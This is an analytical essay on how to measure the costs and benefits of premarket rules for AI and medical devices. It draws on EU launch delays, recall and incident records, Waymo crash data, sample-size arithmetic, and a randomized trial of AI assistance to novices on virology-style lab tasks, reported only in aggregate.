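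The delay of Google's chatbot Bard in June 2023 is harder to classify. The same Irish regulator said that Google had only recently announced a launch for that week and had not supplied a detailed briefing or a privacy risk assessment, TRPlane reported. Google would have launched on time without the law, but it might also have done so under the law if it had sent the documents earlier. ChatGPT had already been available in most of the EU for months under the same law. The delay depended on the rule, on how the regulator applied it and on how Google prepared, so attributing all of it to regulation overstates the delay that no company could have avoided.

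Companies and commentators also disagree about which law is responsible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the laws cited for various delays: the GDPR for Meta, the AI Act for OpenAI, and the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law for the largest platforms) for Apple. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so if the Act slowed OpenAI in 2024, the company changed its behaviour before the rule took effect. Such anticipation is a real effect of a rule, but it is hard for outsiders to distinguish from a company using the rule as an excuse.

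GovAI's main finding would hold despite many errors, since regulation's share would fall to half only if the researchers had misread 22 of the 56 regulatory cases. Comparing the EU with the UK offers another partial check, because their privacy laws are similar but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. Language could explain some of it, though, since a model that works well in English is ready for the UK but not for the whole EU. Future studies could make the attribution easier to test by recording whether the regulator confirmed each delay's cause, only the company named it, or the researchers inferred it.

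The withdrawal of OpenEvidence shows why that would be useful. OpenEvidence is an American service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature and reports about 18 million clinical consultations a month. It became unavailable in the EU and the UK on 27 April 2026. According to hlrnet's *OpenEvidence*, the company's notice attributed this to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the AI Act among other rules.

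De Angelis, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Regulatory Certainty on Medical AI*, suspect lobbying. They point out that the page first listed contact details for particular Members of the European Parliament, and that OpenEvidence removed these details within two days. The notice also cited a 2023 open letter from about 150 European executives that OpenEvidence had not signed, and the company had not joined the AI Pact, the EU's voluntary programme for early compliance. De Angelis and colleagues, most of whom sit on the board of an Italian society for medical AI, still agree that uncertainty holds back innovation. They want a single law for medical AI because many clinical tools fall under both the AI Act and the device regulation.

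The British withdrawal also weakens the company's explanation, since the AI Act doesn't apply to a service offered only in the UK. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* suggests that British guidance has taken a similar approach, which might have worried the company. A shortage of resources for foreign markets seems a less likely reason, since the company was expanding in Africa and Asia by September 2026, according to *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* (Landi, 2026).

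If the company withdrew out of caution or as a form of lobbying, the loss counts as an effect of the AI Act, because European doctors would probably still have had the service without the Act. A withdrawal out of caution should last as long as the uncertainty does, while a protest should end once it succeeds or fails. If the company had some other reason, such as low European revenue, the Act caused none of the loss. The July 2026 amendment offers a test because it postponed the high-risk duties by at least a year. If the company was worried mainly about the August 2026 deadline, it had much less reason to stay away afterwards.

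### What a survey of device makers can show

Researchers can also survey companies, which is one of the few ways to learn about products that never launched. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) reports a survey of companies that sell medical software under the EU device regulation. In April 2025, Svempe emailed 691 manufacturers listed in the EU's device database. Emails to 37 of them failed because the addresses did not work, and 35 of the remaining 654 replied, a response rate of 5.35%.

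Of the 35 companies, 31 reported a significant or severe impact from extra costs, and 22 reported one from extra time. Six of the 26 that had planned a new product had cancelled a launch because of the regulation. Six of the 35 had withdrawn or were withdrawing at least one product from the EU market, and ten were at least considering closing down.

Six of the 35 respondents (17%) cancelled a launch. If the 35 were a random sample, the true share among all manufacturers could be anywhere from about 8% to 33%. But the companies chose whether to reply, and the survey has no data on the 619 that received the email and did not reply. The true share would be 0.9% if none of them had cancelled a launch and 96% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but choosing a figure in between requires an assumption about the companies that did not reply.

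Companies that the regulation had hurt had more reason to answer, which would exaggerate the damage. On the other hand, companies that had already closed could not answer, and some of the dead email addresses may have belonged to them. Svempe notes that 89% of the respondents were small or medium-sized, close to the industry's 90%, and that they came from 13 countries. But respondents similar in size to other manufacturers may still have had a different experience with the regulation.

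One comparison in the survey could have helped separate the regulation's effect from general discontent. The regulation moved some software into a higher risk class, where makers need a notified body and more clinical evidence. If the new requirements caused the delays, those makers should report more trouble than the rest. Svempe found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the requirements were a challenge for every company. But with so few replies, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, so the comparison is not good evidence for or against the requirements having caused the delays.

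The survey also suggests that developers may avoid certification in a way that launch dates would not show. Sixteen of the 35 companies thought certification was not worthwhile when the buyers were individual consumers. Svempe suspects that some developers sell such products as wellness apps, which need no medical certificate. A relabelled app launches on time without a check, so a study of delay would count it as a success even though the rule never applied to it.

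### Putting a value on lost access

A six-month delay matters more for some products than for others, so researchers also need to know what people lose while they wait. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, from the end of March to 28 April 2023, is useful for measuring this because it was sudden, so users had no time to prepare and economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere just before and just after. OpenEvidence's withdrawal would be a weaker experiment because, as De Angelis and colleagues point out, the provider itself shut off access. A company may time its withdrawal for when its absence will be most noticeable.

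Workarounds complicate any estimate from Italy. Suppose that Italian users' total output fell by 4% during the ban and that half of them bypassed the block without losing any output. The other half must then have lost 8%. The 4% figure is the right estimate of the ban's effect on Italy, because the workarounds did reduce the loss. But the 8% figure is the right one for estimating the effect of delaying a product whose users cannot get around the rule, such as software built into a hospital scanner.

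Workarounds may also explain why the fall in software releases that Kreitmeir and Raschky found lasted only two working days. If users find substitutes, multiplying the loss from the first days of a ban by the length of a long delay would overstate the total loss. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and few businesses had built much around it. Losing a comparable share of today's far more capable tools would probably be more disruptive.

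A ban also differs from a late launch because it takes away something people already rely on. They have to change their habits at short notice, which makes the first days unusually disruptive. People waiting for a new product keep their old routines and may not notice a loss, but they miss the months in which they would have learned to use it. An estimate from Italy's ban can therefore overstate the loss in the first week of a launch delay and understate it over the first year.

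## Measuring harm with recalls, incident reports and substitutes for rare events

A product's launch date is usually public, but an injury enters the data only if somebody notices it, suspects the product and reports it. Researchers who want to compare harm with and without a premarket rule mostly have to use recalls and incident reports, which companies and hospitals file to get faults fixed, not to calculate harm rates. The worst harms may be too rare to appear in any reports, in which case researchers have to measure something that happens earlier and more often.

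### What each record contains

| Record | What it documents | Who files it | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recall | A correction or removal of a product, with the FDA's grade for how dangerous the fault is | The company, usually on its own initiative | Faults that nobody found, and harm from products that work as designed |
| US adverse event report | A death, serious injury or malfunction in which a device may have played a part | Manufacturers and hospitals, which have a legal duty to report, and doctors and patients, who may choose to | Events that nobody connected with the device |
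| European field safety notice | A manufacturer's message to customers about a corrective action, such as a recall, a modification or closer monitoring of patients | The manufacturer, which also informs the national authority | Faults that led to no corrective action, and notices that the authority did not publish |

None of these is a count of injuries. A company can recall a product that has hurt nobody. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with their lights flashing, and it reported no collisions. A recall also doesn't prove that the danger has ended. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had fully installed the new software, according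 to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Harm can also be missing from all of these records. If a program for reading scans misses a tumour, the doctor who signed the report appears to have made the mistake, and the patient may never learn that software was involved. An adverse event report shows only that somebody suspected the device, and the cause may have been the surgeon or the illness.

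The recorded severity of a fault depends on who grades it. The FDA grades recalls from Class I (a reasonable chance of death or serious harm) to Class III (little chance of harm), but European notices carried no grade. Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011), in *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, graded notices from 2005 to 2009 by hand. They first rated 102 as severe, then removed 17 that were not corrective actions. When they checked their ratings against the FDA's recall database, they removed 27 more that the agency had put in Class II and added five that they had rated moderate but the agency had put in Class I. This left 63 severe recalls. Without the FDA check, they would have counted 85, about a third too many.

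### The detection effect

Suppose 10% of the devices on sale in each of two countries have a serious defect. One regulator finds 80% of the defects and the other finds 30%.

recorded rate = true rate × share of defects found

Suppose 10% of devices are faulty in each of two countries, but the first country records 80% of the faulty devices and the second records only 30%. The recorded fault rates are then 8% and 3%. The second country looks much safer, although its patients use equally faulty devices and keep using them for longer.

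This detection effect is a particular problem for studies of premarket rules because governments often tighten entry checks and surveillance together, as the EU's device regulation did in 2021. Suppose such a reform lowers the true defect rate from 10% to 6% and raises the share of defects found from 30% to 80%. The recorded rate would rise from 3% to 4.8%. A researcher who trusted the records would conclude that the reform had increased defects by 60%, even though the true rate had fallen by 40%.

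MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving devices, also grew as it added new sources of reports. The economist Matthew Fiedler lists them in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, his response to a study of devices that the FDA had moved to lighter rules. The database began to include reports from hospitals and other care facilities in 1991, from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. A device that hurt the same number of patients every year could therefore have had almost no reports in 1990 and a great many in 1997.

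A comparison group doesn't automatically correct for changes in reporting. Suppose one type of device has 10 reports a year and another has 20. If the database starts to capture twice as large a share of events, the figures become 20 and 40, and the gap between them grows from 10 to 20 with no change in harm. Comparing ratios avoids this error only if reporting improved equally for both types. Fiedler suggests finding older reports from before the database existed, or using only the kinds of report that it captured throughout. The second option is easier, but it leaves fewer events to analyse.

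European researchers also could not tell how many devices were on the market, because manufacturers dealt privately with notified bodies and there was no public record of approvals. Davis and colleagues estimated about 21 severe recalls a year in Europe and found about 21 a year in US studies. They concluded that earlier approval in Europe did not seem to reduce safety.

That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. Davis and colleagues matched 849 of 1,412 European alerts to published notices and multiplied the result by 1.66 to cover the rest, which assumes that the missing alerts were similar. More importantly, equal numbers of recalls mean equal risk only if the two markets had about as many devices and faults were found about equally often in both. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compare recall rates. Their report is also available from MedTech Europe,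 the device industry's association, whose members had an interest in the answer.

The EU has since been building a common device database, but AI devices remain hard to count. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) used the FDA's public list of 903 AI devices to find that companies had recalled 43 of them. They noted that Europe had no such list of AI devices with a CE mark.

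### Incident reports for AI

The best-known public collections of AI failures are the non-profit AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Both draw largely on news coverage. They are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but a change in their totals is weak evidence of a change in safety, because journalists write more about AI when more people are interested in it. A chatbot that insults a customer also makes a better story than a screening tool that wrongly rejects 2% more applicants from one group. Researchers can't calculate a harm rate from either collection, because companies rarely publish how much people use their systems.

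Compulsory reports could be more complete. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission since August 2025. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law, to national authorities. The duty on high-risk providers will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

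This timetable creates a more severe version of the MAUDE problem. If incident reporting and conformity assessment begin together, official reports will rise from nearly zero just as the premarket rule starts. The exempt older systems won't make a good comparison group either. If their providers are also exempt from reporting incidents, those systems will look safer than the ones that passed the new checks. Researchers will need to start measuring harm themselves, in the same way for both groups, before the deadline.

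### Robotaxi crashes and the human benchmark

Robotaxi data come closer to what a study needs. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drove. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can count other companies' crashes but can't calculate their crash rates. A company with a high crash rate has little reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results can't stand for the whole industry.

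*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver across its five cities up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
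| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo's rate comes from about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The human benchmark is the number of police-recorded crashes involving passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, divided by the miles people drove there. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure in the second row to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

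The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars without modern safety features. The comparison therefore shows whether Waymo is safer than today's traffic, and the gap would probably be smaller against sober people in new cars. The mileage data also don't allow adjustment for time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped.

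These are a company's figures about its own product, but the main independent check agrees with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police.

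Comparing robotaxis with human drivers shows how large a detection effect can be. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 robotaxi crashes on public roads were serious enough to compare with those a person would normally report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, against about 4 for human drivers. If the 22% also holds for those cars alone, their unfiltered total was about 290, or nearly 6 per million miles. A researcher who skipped the filtering would then have found a crash rate almost 50% higher than that of human drivers. NHTSA also narrowed the reporting requirement in 2025, so the number of reports should have dropped that year even if the cars drove as before.

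These data don't measure the effect of a premarket rule. California's permit rules for robotaxis are stricter than Arizona's, yet Waymo has more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86) than in Phoenix (0.56). Differences between the cities other than their rules probably explain this, since human drivers also crash more often in both Californian cities than in Phoenix. Waymo also develops one driving system for all its cities, so a fix it made to satisfy California would protect passengers in Phoenix too. A comparison between the cities would then miss that benefit of the stricter rule.

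### How large a study has to be

Even perfect records may contain too few events. A study's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ is the harm rate without the rule and p₂ the rate with it, the number of products needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

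The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. For a rule that halves the harm rate, the formula gives these sample sizes.

| Rate without the rule | Rate with the rule | Products needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

For rare harms, the number of products needed in each group is about 47 divided by the starting rate of harm. That is enough to produce about 47 harmful events in the group without the rule and half as many in the group with it.

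Most AI markets have too few products to compare fault rates under stricter and looser review. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025 (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Even if half of them had gone through a stricter review, and 5% of the others had been faulty, the groups would have been too small to detect reliably that stricter review had halved the fault rate. Incomplete fault records increase the number of products needed. If a database captures only 30% of faults, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.3%, and a study needs about 15,700 products per group instead of 4,700 to detect a halving.

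Counting uses instead of products does not solve the problem, even though one popular product may have millions of uses, because a rule acts on products and a single fault in one of them can affect all its users. Waymo's 271 million miles give a precise crash rate for one company's driving system, but very little information about how crash rates vary between companies, which a researcher would need to know to judge a rule that applied to some of them.

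When a study records no harm at all, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

A clinical trial with no serious injuries among 300 patients is therefore compatible with an injury rate of 1 in 100.

The same arithmetic applies to miles driven. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, after 67.1 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, after 8.6 million miles, it could be as high as 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't rule out that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

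### Substitute outcomes

Researchers who can't wait for enough injuries to occur can measure a substitute, something more common that should predict the harm. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. For example, a trial of a heart drug might measure blood pressure because strokes take years to appear.

Counting the faults that a developer finds and fixes before release can substitute for counting rare harms, since finding faults is one of the main ways a premarket rule could make products safer. But the count also depends on how much the developer tests. If a rule doubles testing, the developer will find more faults even if the products are no worse than before, and might have fixed some of them without the rule. A fairer test would plant the same known faults in several products and compare how many remain after each kind of review.

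Near misses, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, also happen much more often than injuries. They are informative only if a steady share of them would have ended in harm, and that share can differ between the groups a study compares. Rear-end collisions have the same problem as a substitute for all injury crashes, because they make up about a sixth of injury crashes for human drivers and nearly half for Waymo. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, so a researcher who looked only at rear-end collisions would have badly underestimated the overall benefit.

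A substitute measure that predicts harm can even improve while the harm itself increases. In the 1980s doctors gave many survivors of heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a controlled trial that counted deaths, patients taking either of two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

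Most trials of AI medical devices measure substitutes for health outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of these trials the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute, and only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Accuracy matters to patients only if the device remains accurate in ordinary hospitals and leads staff to act differently. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Nurses who get that many alerts may start to ignore the correct ones.

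A premarket rule can also make a substitute measure less reliable. If developers must pass a particular test before release, they will prepare their products for that test, and scores may rise faster than safety. Researchers should therefore judge the rule by at least one measure outside its requirements.

### Controlled trials of a harm pathway

Some AI harms are so severe that nobody should wait for even one to happen before studying them. A leading fear is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers can test a step toward that harm by randomly giving some people access to AI models and comparing how well people do with and without access.

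*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on laboratory tasks that modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

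Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded in either group. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take about 320 people per group by the formula above, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

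The researchers also compared partial progress, which gave them many more events to count. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added a combined estimate, which put the benefit on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. But partial progress is itself a substitute for finishing, and it is unclear how many of the people who got further would ever have finished.

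The scoring of one early preparatory step was also misleading. It implied that 56 of 60 people with AI had got the step right, so their later failures appeared to be due to a lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and the notebooks showed that only 33 had. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to wrong advice from the models, and they found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but gives little reassurance about current ones.

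How much AI seems to help also depends on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. A regulator who looked only at the computer-based trial would probably have overestimated how much the models helped in a laboratory.

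The AI company Reflection ran a smaller trial in 2026, before launching its Beam model. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and had a large outlier, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because everyone in it had an AI model, so it could only compare the two models with each other. With ten people per group, even a jump in success from 10% to 60% would be hard to detect. A premarket rule that accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward companies for running small trials.

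Larger trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running perhaps two such trials a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy.

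The models in the laboratory trial had no filters, so the trial measured roughly the most help that a rule requiring filters could prevent. Adding a third group that used the same models with the filters switched on would test such a rule directly, by showing how much of that help the filters remove.

Even a clear trial result would not show how much real harm follows from success in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They therefore expected harm to rise much less than laboratory success, the substitute measure. But forecasters predicted the trial itself poorly. In a companion survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected 12% of the internet group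 and 27% of the AI group to succeed. There is even less data for checking their estimate about outbreaks.

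## Comparing products approved under stricter and lighter rules

Researchers can randomly give people access to an AI model, but they can rarely assign products at random to strict or light review. Most studies of premarket rules instead compare what happened after products passed different reviews. The data are easy to get because approvals and recalls are often public. But the comparison can easily mislead, because companies choose where to sell a product and regulators choose how closely to examine it, and both choices depend on the product.

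### Devices approved first in Europe or in the US

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied 309 new devices for the heart, skeleton and nervous system that received a European CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They found the devices through press releases and company filings (TechNewsLit, 2016), then searched American, British and German records for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

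The FDA also approved 206 of the 309 devices, 129 of them after Europe and 77 before. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 that the US approved first. After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that Europe-first devices had alerts or recalls at about three times the rate of US-first ones (hazard ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

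The comparison groups devices by where they were approved first, not by which reviews they passed, so it doesn't prove that the American review makes devices safer. All 309 had a CE mark, and 129 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe later passed the American review too. The other 103 had no US approval, although TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* described all 232 that way.

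The FDA may have refused some of those 103 devices, which could be a success for strict review. The makers of others may never have applied, perhaps because a recall in Europe had ended their plans. In such cases the recall explains the missing US approval, not the other way round. The adjusted model partly deals with this by putting devices approved only in Europe in a separate category.

Even for devices that both regions approved, the order of approval may have little to do with how strict the review was. About 40% of these devices reached the US through the lighter 510(k) route, where the median gap between the two approvals was one month. For devices that needed a new premarket approval, the gap was three years.

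Companies could often sell devices in Europe without a large trial, so they also had a reason to take their least tested designs there first. Hwang and colleagues concluded that devices introduced earlier in their development were more likely to cause harm. The lighter rule caused the extra alerts if a trial would have led the makers to fix those devices. But if the designs were harder to get right, the alerts would have come under either rule, and the difference comes from which devices companies chose to take to Europe first.

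The result also depends on only 11 US-first devices with an alert or recall. Five more would have raised the US-first rate from 14% to 21%. If both groups had been on sale for equally long, rates of 27% and 14% would correspond to a hazard ratio of about 2, but the adjusted ratio was 2.9. The groups therefore differed in ways that affect the result, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded.

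### The industry study that found no difference

Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall counted about 21 severe recalls a year in each region, which seemed to show that Europe's earlier approvals did not reduce safety. They worked for the Boston Consulting Group. AdvaMed, the American device industry's trade association, sponsored their study and had an interest in the result. But the two studies also measured such different things that both could be right.

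Hwang and colleagues followed particular devices, whereas Davis and colleagues compared recall totals for Europe and the US, where many of the same devices are sold. Of the 63 severe European recalls Davis and colleagues identified, 23 were also Class I recalls in the US. A faulty infusion pump sold in both regions adds one recall to each total, whichever region approved it first. Shared products therefore make the totals look similar even if the reviews differ greatly.

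Differences in review would also hardly affect most of the devices in the totals. About a third of the severe recalls involved general hospital equipment, such as infusion pumps, catheters and needles, while Hwang and colleagues looked only at prominent new devices in three fields. Suppose that new devices would have had 10 severe European recalls in five years under strict review, and that lighter review doubled this to 20. The total for Europe would rise from 95 to 105. But Davis and colleagues got their estimate of 105 by scaling up a sample of 63, so chance alone could move it by about 25 in either direction. A study of regional totals could therefore easily miss a doubling that a study of new devices would find.

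Davis and colleagues also sorted recalls by cause. They judged that a better premarket process should have caught 46% of the European faults, nearly the same as the 45% in an American study. They concluded that the two systems perform similarly, but the percentages don't show this, because a region with twice as many recalls of every kind would have the same percentages.

Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, reviewed 20 studies of the two systems. They noted that the threshold for issuing a recall may differ between the regions, and concluded that recall rates alone cannot show whether a regulatory system succeeds. The later Hwang study, with Kesselheim as senior author, also relies on recalls and alerts.

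Davis and colleagues excluded radiology and diagnostic devices because these rarely had severe recalls. The same exclusion in a study of AI devices would remove most of them, because radiology accounts for about three-quarters of those the FDA has authorised.

### Learning from earlier markets

A country that adopts products late can have a better safety record even if its review is no better. Suppose a new product causes 30 injuries per 100,000 uses in its first year on sale anywhere and 10 per 100,000 in every later year. The rate falls because the maker fixes faults, doctors learn which patients should avoid the product, and hospitals train their staff. A country that launches the product immediately has the rate of 30 in its first year. A country that starts a year later has the rate of 10, even if its officials did nothing to review the product during the delay.

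This safety gain comes from what was learned while people in other countries used the product first. It benefits people in the late country, but a study that credits it to the review will mislead other governments. If every country waited a year, nobody would use the product during that year, and everyone would then face the rate of 30.

Recall data suggest that faults appear early, though the rate falls more gradually than in this example. Kramer and colleagues cite an analysis of devices cleared through 510(k), which found that companies recalled 1.3 to 1.5% a year during the first four years and 1.0% a year after that. The rate may have fallen partly because devices that were going to fail had already done so.

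Some products are withdrawn before they reach countries with slower approval. TechNewsLit mentions a 2012 FDA report that listed 12 devices approved in Europe that later proved harmful, including breast implants and stents. The list doesn't show whether American patients avoided harm because reviewers spotted the danger or because Europeans discovered it while the reviewers were still waiting for data.

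In *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024) examined 230 high-risk devices that won US premarket approval from 2013 to 2023. Companies had launched 184 of them abroad first, and eight of these had been withdrawn from a market before the FDA approved them. That count understates the learning from foreign launches, because the sample leaves out devices that failed abroad and never won FDA approval.

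Among the 121 devices with a known foreign approval date, the median foreign approval came 5.1 years before the American one. After US approval, companies recalled 31.5% of the devices approved abroad first, compared with 19.6% of the 46 devices that launched in the US first. The recall rate was higher even though experience abroad should have made those devices safer by the time Americans used them. Both groups had passed the same American review, so the review can't explain the gap.

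The more likely explanation is that the foreign-first devices were riskier. About 74% of them were implants, compared with 50% of the US-first devices, and they were also more often life-supporting. US-first launches also rose from two in 2013 to twelve in 2023, so many of those devices had had little time to fail. With only 46 US-first devices, the whole difference could also be due to chance.

Europe can also learn from the stricter American rules. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the American requirements. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors tend not to use a new device much until they see results from the trials run for US approval. If so, Europe's record partly depends on American rules and would probably get worse if the US dropped them.

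For AI, a researcher can reduce this problem by measuring a product's age from its first use anywhere, not from its arrival in the country under study. Suppose an American hiring tool reaches Europe a year after its American release. European applicants may have fewer complaints because the provider has already fixed the tool's worst faults, regardless of what the AI Act required. Providers should learn less from earlier use about faults that depend on local conditions. American customers, for example, would not discover that the tool misreads Romanian diplomas.

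### Confounding by risk

The comparison of pacemakers with blood-pressure cuffs was flawed because of confounding by risk, a form of selection in which a product's danger affects both which review it gets and how often it fails.

*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad et al., 2026) studied 193 devices that won premarket approval, the strictest US route, from 2014 to 2023. Companies had issued serious recalls for 68 of them (35.2%) by July 2025, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer et al., 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%), nearly all of which had gone through the lighter 510(k) route.

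In the strictly reviewed group, 72% of the devices were implants and 31% supported or sustained life, so its failure rate, more than five times as high, doesn't show that strict review makes devices fail. Most AI devices are programs that analyse images. The few that sit inside the body are much more like the strictly reviewed group, and two of the six were recalled, but six devices are too few to prove anything.

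The same pattern appears across the whole device market. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the US market from 2008 to 2017. Companies recalled 27.1% of those with premarket approval and 10.7% of those cleared through 510(k). Compared with 510(k) devices, those with premarket approval had a hazard ratio of 2.74 for any recall and 7.30 for the most dangerous kind.

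Several earlier studies had found the opposite, mainly because they looked only at recalled devices, most of which had come through 510(k). In Dubin and colleagues' data, 510(k) devices accounted for 97% of recalls, but they also made up 99% of all devices.

Even counting the devices is difficult, because when a company modifies a device that has premarket approval, the FDA usually files the change as a supplement to the original approval. An earlier team counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, probably by including supplements, and estimated a 0.45% chance of a Class I recall. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals, found 310 in ten years, and estimated a chance of about 6%. AI developers update their products often, so a study that counts every version as a new product could make the recall rate look more than ten times lower.

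A rule that works can look harmful. Suppose strict review halves the recall rate for both implants and software, but most implants go through strict review and most software does not.

| | Recalled after strict review | Recalled after light review |
|---|---|---|
| Implants | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Software | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| All products | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

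In the bottom row, strictly reviewed products appear more than twice as likely to fail, even though strict review made both implants and software safer. Comparing products of the same kind shows this benefit.

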